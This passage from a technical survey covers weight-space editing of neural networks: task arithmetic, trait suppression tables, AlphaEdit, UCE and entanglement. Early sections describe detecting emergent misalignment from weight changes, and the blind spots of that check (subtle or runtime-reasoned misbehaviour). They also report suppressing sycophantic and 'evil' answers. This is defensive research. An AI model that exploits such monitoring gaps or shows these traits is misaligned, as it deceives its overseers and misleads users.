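In a third experiment, Fierro and Roger trained a model never to refuse arithmetic problems, then tried to restore its refusal of harmful questions phrased as arithmetic, using only blatantly harmful requests as examples. Weight steering succeeded, but activation steering did not. Mixing the examples into the arithmetic training also generalised surprisingly far. Fierro and Roger compared weight steering with only one form of activation steering and tuned their own method very little.

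### Monitoring training with a weight direction

A direction in weight space can also help check what a training run has done. Fierro and Roger measured the cosine similarity between "evil" directions and the weight changes from other fine-tuning runs. Some of these runs used data known to cause emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. With a few odd exceptions, the similarity predicted which runs had used such data.

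Comparing weights does not require finding a prompt on which the model misbehaves. A probe on activations can detect bad behaviour only once it is active, while a weight comparison could in principle catch it before deployment. However, the comparison produces a single number of uncertain reliability, and it is not obvious what a developer should do if that number is moderately high. Fierro and Roger also point out that the direction comes from misbehaviour that people can recognise, so it may miss subtler kinds. It would entirely miss any bad behaviour that a model arrives at by reasoning as it runs.

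### When two edits are independent

An editor who wants two changes at once can add both differences to the weights. The result is predictable only if each edit changes the output on its own inputs and nowhere else. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, call this property weight disentanglement. For two task vectors and a network f, it requires

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) = f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁) for inputs x from task 1

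and the same with the roles swapped for task 2. On inputs from neither task, the output must be that of the original model. They measure departures from this by applying both edits and counting how often the prediction differs from the one with the relevant edit alone.

The condition can fail in two ways. The first is that one edit directly changes the model's output on the other task's inputs. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, show that for small edits, the change caused by task 2's edit τ₂ on an input x is τ₂ᵀ∇f(x), where ∇f(x) is the output's sensitivity to each weight. This change has to be zero on every input from task 1.

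The edits can also amplify each other. Suppose one layer multiplies its input by 2 and the next multiplies by 3, so an input of 1 gives 6. Raising only the first multiplier to 3 gives 9, a gain of 3. Raising only the second to 4 gives 8, a gain of 2. Doing both gives 12, a gain of 6 rather than the 5 you get by adding the separate gains. The extra 1 is a cross-term, which neither edit produces by itself.

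Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that pairs of task vectors in CLIP were nearly independent at edit strengths near zero, but that the error grew once both strengths exceeded 1. Independence also depends on the original training. When they fine-tuned a network from random weights, it scored an average of 48.5 per cent on single tasks, but adding all eight task vectors to the random weights gave a score of only 5.5 per cent, compared with 5.3 per cent before any training.

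Fine-tuning a linear approximation of the network around θ₀, instead of the network itself, removes cross-terms completely. For the smallest CLIP model, this raised the accuracy of the eight-task sum from 71.4 to 76.5 per cent, but that was only 85.4 per cent of what the linear models achieved on their tasks separately. Since a linear model has no cross-terms, the remaining loss must come from each edit directly changing outputs on the other tasks' inputs, or from scaling every edit down to limit those changes.

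Ilharco and colleagues suggested that sums work because task vectors are nearly orthogonal. The most similar pairs came from related tasks, such as two sets of handwritten or photographed digits. But near-orthogonality doesn't guarantee that edits won't interfere. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a finding that whole task vectors can have a small cosine similarity even when their main directions overlap heavily. For example, suppose two rank-one edits both write along u, but one responds to the first input coordinate and the other to the second. Their cosine similarity is zero, yet an input of (1, 1) triggers both and gets twice the push along u.

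The definition suits image tasks better than traits, because photographs of cars and photographs of digits are separate inputs, whereas a single question can lead a model to both flatter the user and invent facts. For traits, the practical test is whether each edit still works when combined with the others and whether the model keeps its other abilities.

### Suppressing three traits at once

Perin and colleagues ran such a test with "evil" answers, hallucination and sycophancy. They used system prompts that ask for each trait, and added up the edits against all three. Lower trait scores mean stronger suppression:

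| Model | Method | Evil | Hallucination | Sycophancy | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 95.4 | 97.5 | 92.1 | 68.3 | 77.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Activation steering | 17.1 | 56.2 | 28.3 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Steer2Edit | 0.5 | 12.5 | 2.1 | 39.3 | 32.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Training-free task vectors | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 68.4 | 79.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Task vectors | 0.3 | 44.7 | 6.2 | 59.6 | 32.9 |
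| Llama 3.1 8B | Contrastive weight steering | 0.0 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 61.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 69.9 | 79.9 | 64.7 | 71.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Activation steering | 1.2 | 29.2 | 3.3 | 70.6 | 6.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Steer2Edit | 2.1 | 36.5 | 10.7 | 49.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Training-free task vectors | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 69.7 | 69.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Task vectors | 3.2 | 31.8 | 6.5 | 71.8 | 74.0 |
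| Qwen 2.5 7B | Contrastive weight steering | 0.0 | 0.1 | 6.8 | 70.4 | 60.5 |

Ordinary task vectors on Llama are the clearest case of edits that work separately but fail when combined. Subtracting them one at a time lowered the GSM8K score by 1.2, 1.5 and 0.4 points. Subtracting them in pairs lowered it by 5 to 13 points, and subtracting all three lowered it by 44. The combined edit was also less effective at reducing hallucination, which scored 44.7 with all three edits and 26.0 with the single edit.

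The score of 1.5 for contrastive weight steering has a different cause, which is the edit against hallucination. That edit alone left the GSM8K score at 0.3 per cent, while the edits against evil and sycophancy together kept it at 76.9. The hallucination edit left MMLU at 64.2 per cent, so checking only MMLU would have shown a modest loss. In MMLU, a model picks one of four given answers, whereas in GSM8K it has to write out a solution.

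The training-free edit lowered Qwen's GSM8K score by 8.9 points. The hallucination part alone lowered it by 5.9 points, so most of the loss did not come from combining edits. Task vectors preserved more of Qwen's arithmetic ability but left much more hallucination. With contrastive weight steering, the edit against evil reduced Qwen's GSM8K score to 15.7 per cent, and adding the edit against hallucination brought it back up to 54.2 per cent. Evidently, the side effects of two edits can offset each other as well as add up.

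The training-free edit was the best overall on Llama. The edited model scored 79.2 on GSM8K, compared with 77.1 for the original, a gain small enough that it may be due to chance. However, the coherence of its answers to the sycophancy prompts fell to 61, below the cut-off of 70 for single edits.

### How far to trust the comparison

Perin and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves. They tuned each method's strength to amplify a trait, then reversed the sign to suppress it, without retuning for suppression or for sums. They treated every method the same way, but this can hurt a method whose best strength differs between amplification and suppression. For contrastive weight steering, the tuning selected six times the difference w for hallucination on Llama and fourteen times for evil on Qwen, the two single edits after which arithmetic collapsed. The method's four other single edits,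 at strengths from 4 to 18, kept GSM8K scores above 74 per cent, so a high strength alone doesn't explain the failures.

The methods also changed very different amounts of the network. The training-free edits changed only attention output matrices, in 6 layers of Llama for two traits and 17 for the third. Their strengths were 0.04, 0.05 and 0.03, so where all three overlap, the sum changes a matrix by at most 12 per cent of its size, or about 7 per cent if the steering vectors are orthogonal. The ordinary task vectors came from five passes through the training data, which changed every linear layer, the embeddings and the final matrix. Ilharco and colleagues found that a few hundred training steps were enough for two image task vectors to add well, and that high learning rates harm sums more than they harm single models. Shorter training or a lower learning rate might therefore have improved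 the task vectors' results.

Perin and colleagues' sycophancy results agree with Fierro and Roger's. Contrastive weight steering lowered the sycophancy score on Llama from 92.1 to 24.9, compared with 53.7 for activation steering, and on Qwen to 5.8, compared with 10.9. GSM8K scores stayed at or above their original level on both models. Fierro and Roger report on sycophancy, evil and refusal, but not hallucination, so their results don't contradict the collapse after the hallucination edit. They might have missed a similar loss anyway, because they checked side effects only with narrow multiple-choice tests, and they say the method needs broader testing.

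### What makes a sum collapse

It seems natural to blame the collapse of a sum on cross-terms. Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, tested this directly on Qwen2.5 models, mostly the one with 1.5 billion weights. He ran each prompt through the original model, through a model with each edit, and through one with both, then computed the cross-term in the residual stream:

I = h(both) − h(first only) − h(second only) + h(neither)

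In the example with two multipliers, I = 12 − 9 − 8 + 6 = 1. Zhu subtracted I from the activations of combined models that had collapsed, so that the effects of the edits added up exactly. This restored none of the lost performance in two kinds of collapse at two model sizes. He concludes that the damage comes from the individual weight changes and that the cross-term only accompanies it.

This does not necessarily conflict with the results for task vectors on Llama, where the arithmetic losses from the separate vectors sum to 3 points but adding the vectors together lowers the score by 44. A test score does not change in proportion to the activations, so a model may make no mistakes after a shift of one unit but fail after a shift of three, even if the shifts add perfectly. This is only a possible explanation for Perin and colleagues' result, because Zhu did not test their edits.

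Zhu's finding counts against cross-terms as the cause of the damage, but it doesn't rule out every kind of interference between edits. One edit's direct effect on another's inputs is part of the individual changes and could still do the damage. In practice, the finding favours smaller edits over attempts to correct the interaction afterwards. Zhu also found that the size of the interaction is a poor guide for choosing a method. Among the collapsed models, the method that best preserved behaviour had the highest measured interference.

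### Making weight differences add more cleanly

Liu and colleagues intervene during fine-tuning. Their method, OrthoReg, adds a penalty for each changed matrix,

‖ΔWᵀΔW − I‖²

where I is now the identity matrix. The penalty is zero when the columns of the weight change ΔW are orthogonal to each other and have length 1. This controls the size of each edit, and Liu and colleagues argue that it also makes the changes from separate runs more nearly orthogonal, which their measurements on CLIP confirm.

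On the largest CLIP model, OrthoReg raised the accuracy of the eight-task sum from 84.1 to 88.2 per cent. As a share of the separately fine-tuned models' accuracy, it rose from 89.2 to 100.1 per cent, which Liu and colleagues read as an almost complete absence of interference. But these figures imply that the separate models averaged about 94 per cent without OrthoReg's penalty and 88 per cent with it, so part of the relative improvement seems to come from weaker single models. The four-point gain in the sum's accuracy is therefore the safer measure.

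*Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2025) splits existing task vectors into shared and unique parts. For each layer, it finds the output directions that several task vectors have in common, counting two directions as shared if they lie within about 23 degrees of each other. The split is informative only if each vector changes the output along a limited number of directions, since vectors that change it along all of them share everything.

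They applied this to toxicity in Llama 2 7B. They fine-tuned the model on toxic text, compared the task vector with those of seven other fine-tuned versions, trained on material such as physics and general instructions, and subtracted only the unique part:

| Edit to Llama 2 7B | ToxiGen (%) | RealToxicityPrompts (%) | Average of four ability tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 51.4 | 35.9 |
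| Whole task vector subtracted | 73.1 | 17.3 | 31.5 |
| Unique part subtracted | 32.1 | 5.9 | 34.2 to 34.7 |

The abstract describes the drop on ToxiGen as 47 per cent, but it is 47 percentage points, or 59 per cent of the original figure. The last row combines two edits, each made from the training text of one benchmark, which helps explain the low toxicity scores. Using more comparison models gave a cleaner edit, and using only two did the most harm to other abilities.

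Damirchi and colleagues also combined three animation styles and a pixel art style in the image generator Flux. Adding the whole task vectors degraded the picture and removed the pixelated look, plausibly because the animation styles reinforced what they had in common. Adding only the part unique to each vector kept all four styles visible. The evidence is a set of example images, without a numerical score.

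Neither method has been well tested on sums of language-model traits. Liu and colleagues tested image classifiers, and Damirchi and colleagues subtracted a single trait from Llama. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) gives some reason for caution. The study combined up to twelve public fine-tuned versions of each of four language models and ran the combined models on sixteen standard tests. Of six methods, only plain addition of task vectors reliably improved on the original model, generally by less than 1 per cent. The methods designed to reduce interference brought no notable gain.

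That result partly reflects the settings. TIES-Merging, which drops small changes and those whose signs conflict, added an average of the task vectors at a strength of 0.1, while plain addition used their full sum, so the TIES model was bound to stay closer to the original. Hitit and colleagues also measured general ability across models trained for different purposes, rather than the suppression of three chosen traits.

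## Precision: measuring and limiting unintended change

Edits can interfere with each other, and even a single edit usually changes more than its maker intended. A precise edit changes the concept wherever it occurs, leaves other behaviour unchanged, and has an effect that scales with the edit strength.

Changing a concept and preserving other behaviour are separate demands. An edit with a strength of zero preserves all other behaviour but doesn't change the concept. An edit that makes a model answer "I don't know" to every question removes a false belief everywhere, but it also removes all the true ones.

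Researchers who edit facts have names for the first two demands. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) split the first into efficacy, meaning the model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit, and generalisation, meaning it also gives that answer when the prompt is rephrased. They call the second specificity. The third has no counterpart in fact editing, because a model either places the Space Needle in Paris or doesn't.

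An edit can look complete on one test and weak on another. Perin and colleagues used a training-free edit to suppress "evil" answers in Llama 3.1 8B. When system prompts encouraged such answers, the edit lowered the model's score for the trait from 95.4 to 0.5. On Moral Stories, a test of moral judgement, the same edit raised accuracy only from 50.1 to 55.5 per cent. An edit that strengthened the trait lowered accuracy to 45.7 per cent, so both edits moved accuracy in the expected direction.

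Making an edit's effect proportional to its strength is harder. The edited layer's output changes in exact proportion to the strength, but later layers are nonlinear. Even when Flovik edited a classifier's last layer, accuracy changed suddenly rather than steadily.

### How much a rank-one edit disturbs

A rank-one edit λ u kᵀ shifts the output for an input h by λ(kᵀh)u, so it leaves the output unchanged only when h is orthogonal to k. Few real inputs are orthogonal to k, so nearly every output changes slightly.

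If u has length 1, the squared length of the shift is λ²(kᵀh)². Averaging this over ordinary inputs gives

average squared change = λ² kᵀSk

where S is the average of hhᵀ, a matrix that records how large the inputs are in each direction. Suppose a layer receives (2, 1) half the time and (0, 3) the other half. S then has 2 and 5 on its diagonal and 1 in the other two places. For k = (1, 0) and λ = 0.5, the average squared change is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. For k = (0, 1), it is 0.25 × 5 = 1.25, because these inputs are larger along the second coordinate.

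Halving λ halves the shift on every input, including those with the concept, so the ratio of wanted to unwanted change in the layer's output stays the same. Improving that ratio requires a better k. In Steer2Edit, Sun and colleagues use k = Wᵀv, where v is the steering vector. Before they scale k to length 1, kᵀSk is the average of (vᵀWh)², where vᵀWh is the component's existing output along v. Their edit therefore has little effect on ordinary text only if the component already writes little along v there.

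The formula measures how far outputs move, not how much harm the edit does. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split MLP matrices in Llama 3 8B into rank-one pieces by singular value decomposition, then made random changes of equal size to the matrices. Changes triggered by the input directions of the largest pieces sharply lowered scores on language tests, while changes triggered by those of the smallest had little effect.

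This may be partly because ordinary inputs have large components in the directions the largest pieces respond to, which would increase kᵀSk. But Zhang and colleagues saw similar trends when they sorted the changes by output direction, which does not affect kᵀSk. The harm therefore depends on the output directions an edit changes as well as the inputs that trigger it.

### Protecting chosen inputs

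One way to limit the disturbance is to list inputs that the edit must not affect and make k orthogonal to them. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, published at ICLR 2025, do this for fact edits. They estimate what to protect from the keys of 100,000 Wikipedia facts, where a key is the input that the edited MLP matrix receives for a fact. These keys form the columns of a matrix K₀. The eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ with an eigenvalue of zero are directions in which none of the keys has a component. With these eigenvectors as the columns of U₀, the projection onto them is

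P = U₀U₀ᵀ

Replacing a weight change Δ with ΔP leaves the output for every protected key unchanged:

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

For a rank-one edit, this amounts to replacing k with Pk. AlphaEdit looks for a change of this form that stores the new facts, disturbs earlier edits as little as possible and stays small. If K₁ holds the keys of the new facts, R the differences between their desired and current outputs, and K_p the keys of earlier edits, the solution is

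ΔP = R K₁ᵀP (K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

MEMIT's formula omits P and uses K₀K₀ᵀ instead of I. MEMIT therefore balances errors on old facts against errors on new ones, whereas AlphaEdit is meant to prevent errors on the protected facts entirely.

In practice the protection is approximate. K₀ has many more columns than the layer has inputs, and the eigenvalues of K₀K₀ᵀ are rarely exactly zero, so AlphaEdit treats every eigenvalue up to 0.01 as zero. K₀K₀ᵀ is the matrix S for the protected keys, apart from a scale factor, so the method allows only those k for which kᵀSk is very small.

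Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, 100 at a time, using deliberately false statements from the CounterFact dataset. AlphaEdit reached an efficacy of 98.9 per cent, compared with 65.7 for MEMIT. Specificity, which CounterFact tests on closely related subjects, fell from 89.5 per cent to 67.9 with AlphaEdit and to 51.6 with MEMIT, so even AlphaEdit changed many answers it should have left alone. AlphaEdit's theorem covers the sampled keys, which the test subjects may not resemble.

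Each protected input can also reduce the directions available for an edit. An edit with k = (1, 0) acts at full strength on the input (1, 0), at half strength on (0.5, 1) and not at all on (0, 2). To protect (0.5, 1), an editor projects k onto the direction orthogonal to it, which gives (0.8, −0.4). The new edit has no effect on (0.5, 1) and keeps 0.8 of its effect on (1, 0). However, it now shifts the output for (0, 2) by −0.8, as much as for its target and in the opposite direction. Protecting (0, 2) as well would rule out any edit, because in two dimensions only the zero vector is orthogonal to both inputs.

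A real layer has thousands of dimensions, but each independent protected input leaves one fewer for the edit to use. The more the protected inputs resemble the target, the less of the original k remains.

### Unified Concept Editing: a compromise between editing and protecting

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (UCE; Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) uses a penalty where AlphaEdit uses a strict constraint. UCE edits Stable Diffusion, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. At each step, cross-attention layers bring in the prompt. In each of these layers, UCE changes the two matrices applied to the prompt's text embeddings.

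For each matrix W, the editor supplies a list E of embeddings to edit, each with a target output v*, and a list Q of embeddings to protect. UCE finds the new matrix W′ that minimises

Σ_E ‖W′c − v*‖² + Σ_Q ‖W′c − Wc‖²

where c is an embedding from the list under each sum. The solution is

W′ = (Σ_E v*cᵀ + Σ_Q Wccᵀ)(Σ_E ccᵀ + Σ_Q ccᵀ)⁻¹

In the two-dimensional example, the methods give these results. The last three columns show what fraction of the intended shift each input receives:

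| Protected inputs | Method | k | (1, 0) | (0.5, 1) | (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Plain edit | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (0.5, 1) | Projection | (0.8, −0.4) | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |
| (0.5, 1) | UCE | (1, −0.5) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Both | Projection | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | UCE | (0.83, −0.08) | 0.83 | 0.33 | −0.17 |

With both inputs protected, UCE still makes most of the edit, at the price of some change to each of them.

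The kind of edit depends on v*. To erase an artist's style, UCE sets v* to the original matrix's output for a general word such as "art". To tone down nudity, it uses the output for an empty prompt. To balance the genders shown for a profession, it uses the output for the profession's embedding plus multiples of the embeddings for "male" and "female".

Gandikota and colleagues took a list of 1,000 artists, erased some of them and protected the rest. They then generated pictures from ordinary photo captions and measured how well the pictures matched the captions (higher is better) and how far they were from real photographs (lower is better):

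| Artists erased | Match with caption | Distance from real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.3 | 14.5 |
| 50 | 31.2 | 15.1 |
| 100 | 30.1 | 15.1 |
| 500 | 21.1 | 72.4 |
| 1,000 | 16.8 | 85.5 |

Image quality held up to about 100 erasures and had collapsed by 500. Individual images began to change earlier. One score measures how much an image differs from the one the original model makes from the same prompt and noise. It rose from 0.05 after one erasure to 0.22 after 50, when the averages in the table had barely changed.

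The two lists always totaled 1,000 artists, so the number of constraints on the matrix stayed the same while the share requiring a change grew. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that the model needs some minimum number of artists to generate images well.

Erasing objects did less damage. Ten kinds of object, such as French horns and parachutes, were erased one at a time, without a list of concepts to protect. On average, a classifier recognised the erased object in 2.6 per cent of pictures, down from 78.2 per cent before the edit, and the other nine in 79.8 per cent, up from 78.2. With a fine-tuning method, the figures after erasure were 12.6 per cent for the erased object and 63.2 per cent for the others.

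UCE sets the strength of each edit by trial and error, because the same multiple of "female" can overcorrect one profession and undercorrect another. After each edit, it generates test pictures, counts the genders with a classifier and adjusts each profession separately. Once a profession's ratio is right, UCE adds it to the protected list. Over 35 professions, the average deviation from an equal split fell from 0.67 to 0.22, where 1 means only one gender appears.

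UCE is still a common baseline. *PIU* (2026) presents a method for making a face generator forget particular people, and counts UCE among the strongest established model-editing methods for erasing a concept.

### What it costs to suppress memorised text

An editor can protect whatever matters most to the model's performance on average, without listing specific inputs to protect. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* to stop language models from reciting their training texts.

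They rely on an approximation called K-FAC, which estimates the curvature of the loss, the model's error in predicting text. Under this approximation, a small change λ u kᵀ to a trained model raises the loss roughly in proportion to

λ² (uᵀGu)(kᵀSk)

Here G is the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. The second factor also appears in the formula for the average squared change. The first measures how much a change along the output direction u affects the loss, which that formula leaves out.

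Merullo and colleagues write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces built from the eigenvectors of G and S. They rank the pieces by curvature, the product of the two eigenvalues, keep the top pieces that together account for 60 per cent of the total curvature, and delete the rest. They reason that each memorised passage relies on directions that few other texts use, so the curvature in these directions is low when averaged over many texts.

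Editing two MLP matrices in each of three layers of OLMo 2 7B cut the share of memorised training passages that the model completed word for word from 99.9 to 3.4 per cent. For memorised historical quotations not used in the tuning, the share fell from 99.9 to 16.1 per cent. A rival method that learns from examples of what to forget left 60.0 per cent of the quotations intact. Editing the matrices also raised perplexity on ordinary text from 19.0 to 22.8.

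The damage to other abilities was very uneven:

| Ability | Score as a percentage of the original |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106 |
| Answering questions with the source text supplied | 93–99 |
| Recalling facts from memory | 74–86 |
| Arithmetic | 66–74 |

In one school maths problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. On a harder version of MMLU, its mathematics score fell from 23.4 to 15.8 per cent, while its computer science score stayed at about 26. It also lost far more of the rarer kinds of fact than of the common ones. Accuracy on who runs which company dropped by 78 per cent, but accuracy on each country's largest city hardly changed.

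Merullo and colleagues could not determine whether the model memorises sums or calculates them with precise machinery that few other tasks use. In either case, a direction with low average curvature can still be essential to a task that makes up a small part of the text. The average squared change has the same weakness, because it can be small even when the change on a rare kind of input is large.

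Side effects can also be beneficial. Merullo and colleagues trained an image classifier on data with 10 per cent wrong labels and edited it in the same way. The edit reduced its recall of the wrong labels from 81.6 to 3.5 per cent and raised its accuracy on new images from 67.0 to 71.7 per cent.

Interventions that look harmless can also weaken a model's safety behaviour, as Perin and colleagues warn.

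### What thousands of edits cost

Side effects too small to notice after one edit can add up over many. Suppose each of 2,000 edits shifts a typical output vector by 1 per cent of its length. The total shift is 20 times the vector's length if all the shifts point the same way, but about 45 per cent of its length if they are all orthogonal to one another.

MEMIT works poorly when applied repeatedly. When Zhang and colleagues used it on Llama 3 8B in 20 rounds of 100 facts, both the edits and the model's general abilities held up for about ten rounds but had almost completely collapsed by the twentieth. By then, the most important directions of the edited matrix were nearly at right angles to the original ones. Their remedy, REVIVE, removes any part of an edit that reads from or writes to those original directions.

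AlphaEdit raised the limit, and Fang and colleagues found general abilities intact after 3,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reproduced its main results and continued to 10,000 edits. In Llama 3 8B, efficacy fell from 99.3 per cent after 2,000 edits to 49.0 per cent after 5,000, about the same as choosing at random between the old and new answers. After 10,000 edits, the model's MMLU score had fallen from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1.

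The exact limit is uncertain. GPT-J also fell to 48.3 per cent after 5,000 edits but was back at 97.8 after 10,000, and Suresh and Hariharan do not know whether the recovery is real. Other work supports a limit in this range. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) found that earlier methods had deteriorated significantly by 4,000 edits, and *HiEdit* (2026) reports a sharp decline in most general abilities after 5,000.

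An edit's success also depends on the type of model. AlphaEdit reached an efficacy of only 45.3 per cent on Gemma 2 2B. Suresh and Hariharan suspect the cause is a step that rescales the output of each MLP block before it enters the residual stream. With this rescaling, the edit no longer shifts the stream by λ(kᵀh)u, as its calculation assumes.

More recent editors remain stable over many more edits. *HiEdit* kept most general abilities close to their original level after 10,000 edits and still performed well after 20,000. Ma and colleagues found that the editors that remain stable for this long all standardise the layer's input and the gradient at its output for each new fact, using a running mean and standard deviation over all the edits so far. Performance collapsed without this step, whereas with it early edits even made later ones more successful, because the running statistics became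 more accurate. Ma and colleagues prove that, if the gradients drift slowly enough, successive changes become nearly orthogonal and stay limited in size, which is the favourable case in the calculation above.

Another approach confines edits to a separate store. *EngramEdit* (2026) changes only the embeddings of short word sequences, in models that have a dedicated memory for them. After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96 per cent of its average score on six general tests, although its score for recognising paraphrases fell more than the others.

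Collapse can therefore now be avoided for up to about 20,000 fact edits. This is only limited reassurance for concept edits, which are meant to affect many more inputs and so probably use up the network's capacity for edits faster. Images from models edited with UCE broke down somewhere between 100 and 500 erased styles.

### What a sound test needs

A sound test uses several unrelated benchmarks. The edit against hallucination that ruined a model's school arithmetic lowered its MMLU score by only a few points, and most of the damage from the memorisation edit would not have shown up on a logic test. The original model also has to do well on each benchmark, because an edit can't remove an ability the model never had. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, GPT-J and GPT-2 XL scored poorly before Suresh and Hariharan edited them and stayed at that level through 10,000 edits. Llama 3 8B started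 much higher and gradually fell to their level.

The test should also include a random edit of equal size, to show how much damage comes from disturbing the weights at all. Matching the size of the weight change is not enough, because Zhang and colleagues' random changes of the same size ranged from nearly harmless to ruinous. A randomly drawn k may also lie in a direction where ordinary inputs are small, so the control does too little damage and makes the real edit look worse than it is. A stricter control keeps λ and k and draws only u at random, which shifts the layer's output by exactly as much as the real edit on every input, but in a different direction.

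At least part of any test of an edit should have the model write its own answers. The usual efficacy score measures only whether the new answer is more probable than the old one, so a model can pass even if it would write neither. Suresh and Hariharan closely matched AlphaEdit's published probability scores, yet their edited models produced incoherent text. They found a likely fault in the code that generates text, but working around it helped only the unedited models. It is still unclear whether the edits or another fault caused the remaining incoherence, which the probability scores did not reveal. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) evaluates edits on text that the model generates.

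Finally, an editor should test a range of strengths, since one method can seem gentler than another only because its edit is weaker. Perin and colleagues applied both their edit and activation steering to the same layer of Llama 3.1 8B at many strengths and compared trait scores with MMLU scores. Their edit gave the better trade-off, which is stronger evidence than a comparison at one setting each. Testing a range also shows whether the effect grows steadily with strength. If the concept barely changes until the text becomes incoherent, the editor has no usable control over it.

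## Entanglement: why editing one concept moves others

A good test can show that an edit moved a second concept, but not why. There are three possible causes. The two concepts' directions may overlap, so that subtracting one also subtracts part of the other. The same weights may produce both concepts. Or the network may have learned that the concepts go together and compute one from the other. These causes call for different remedies, and a learned association may not need fixing at all.

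### Overlapping directions

Suppose a layer's output is o, and an editor removes the direction v from it with strength a, which gives o − a v(v·o). Later layers read a second concept along another direction, w, also of length 1. Before the edit their reading was w·o. After it, the reading is

w·o − a (v·o)(v·w)

so the edit changes it by −a (v·o)(v·w). In the earlier projection example, o was (2, 1) and v was (0.6, 0.8). If w is (1, 0), the reading starts at 2. Both v·o = 2 and v·w = 0.6 are positive, so removing v completely lowers the reading by 1.2, to 0.8. The second concept has lost more than half its strength. If v·w were negative, removing v would have strengthened it.

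The change depends on both the overlap and how much of the removed concept the output contains. Spillover can therefore be one-sided on a particular input, even though v·w is the same in both directions. For the output (0, 1), removing v shifts the reading of w from 0 to −0.48, but removing w doesn't change the reading of v, because the output has no component along w.

An editor who knows another concept's direction, w, can protect that concept by making the edit orthogonal to w, as Kim and colleagues did for refusals. But a network represents far more concepts than anyone can list, so an editor can't protect all of them this way.

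According to the superposition hypothesis, a network may represent more concepts than its activation space has dimensions. At most n directions can be mutually orthogonal in n dimensions, so some of the concepts' directions must overlap. For example, two dimensions can hold three concepts along (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), where every pair has a dot product of about −0.5. If only the first concept is present, at strength 1, the activation's dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A layer that sets negative numbers to zero then recovers the correct strengths of 1, 0 and 0.

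The packing works less well when concepts occur together. If the first two concepts are both present, the output is (0.5, 0.87), and each has a reading of 0.5 instead of 1. Removing the first concept from this output raises the second's reading from 0.5 to 0.75.

Overlaps can be much smaller in a real network. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/64, so removing 2 units of one changes the reading of the other by about 0.03. One such shift is probably harmless, but the edit shifts the reading of nearly every concept in the space. Related concepts are also likely to overlap more than random directions.

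The formula applies only to the reading at the edited layer. Hewitt's two steering vectors, when added together, steer toward an unrelated task, which no dot product with a fixed direction would predict. An editor therefore has reason to expect little spillover when overlaps are small, but still has to test for it.

### Shared weights

Two concepts can have orthogonal directions and still depend on the same weights. Suppose a neuron adds a multiple of (1, 1) to the residual stream, where (1, 0) represents one concept and (0, 1) another. Projecting out the first concept changes the neuron's vector to (0, 1) and leaves its contribution to the second unchanged. Deleting the neuron removes its contribution to both. Whether shared weights cause side effects therefore depends on the kind of edit. If two concepts' directions overlap, however, any edit that writes along one direction also disturbs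 the other concept.

In *The Ups and Downs of Backprop Weights*, Chindemi and Grewe (2026) explain what they call weight entanglement by comparing a network to an electric motor. A mechanic can replace a worn bearing because it is a separate part with its own job. If every part contributed to every job, any repair would mean retuning or rebuilding the whole motor. They add that evidence of overlapping directions does not by itself show which weights implement which function.

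Safety and helpfulness are a practical example of entanglement. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) found that the neurons most important for a language model's safety overlap heavily with those most important for its helpfulness, while the neurons for reasoning are distinct. Activating the shared neurons as helpfulness training does made the model less safe, and activating them as safety training does made it less helpful. An editor can't avoid this trade-off by choosing neurons more carefully, because the two behaviours require different activations of the same neurons.

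### Learned associations

Flovik's tower feature shows how several classes can depend on one concept. The photographs that activated it most were of churches and petrol pumps, but suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps and left churches largely unaffected. Accuracy on chain saws rose slightly. Enhancing the feature had the opposite effects on pumps and chain saws.

Flovik attributes the difference between churches and pumps to the other evidence the classifier has for each. It seems to rely on the tower feature to recognise column-shaped pumps, but it can also recognise a church by its stained glass or steeple. For chain saws, he suggests the network learned a spurious negative correlation, so that a tower counts as evidence against a chain saw.

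The overlap formula can describe such associations if w is a class's row of weights in the last layer. The row has a positive component along the tower direction if towers are evidence for the class, and a negative one if they are evidence against it. An association in the last layer is therefore an overlap, which the network learned because it improved its predictions on the training images. An editor could protect petrol pumps by making the edit orthogonal to their row, but the classifier would then still use towers to recognise pumps, which may be what the editor wanted to stop.

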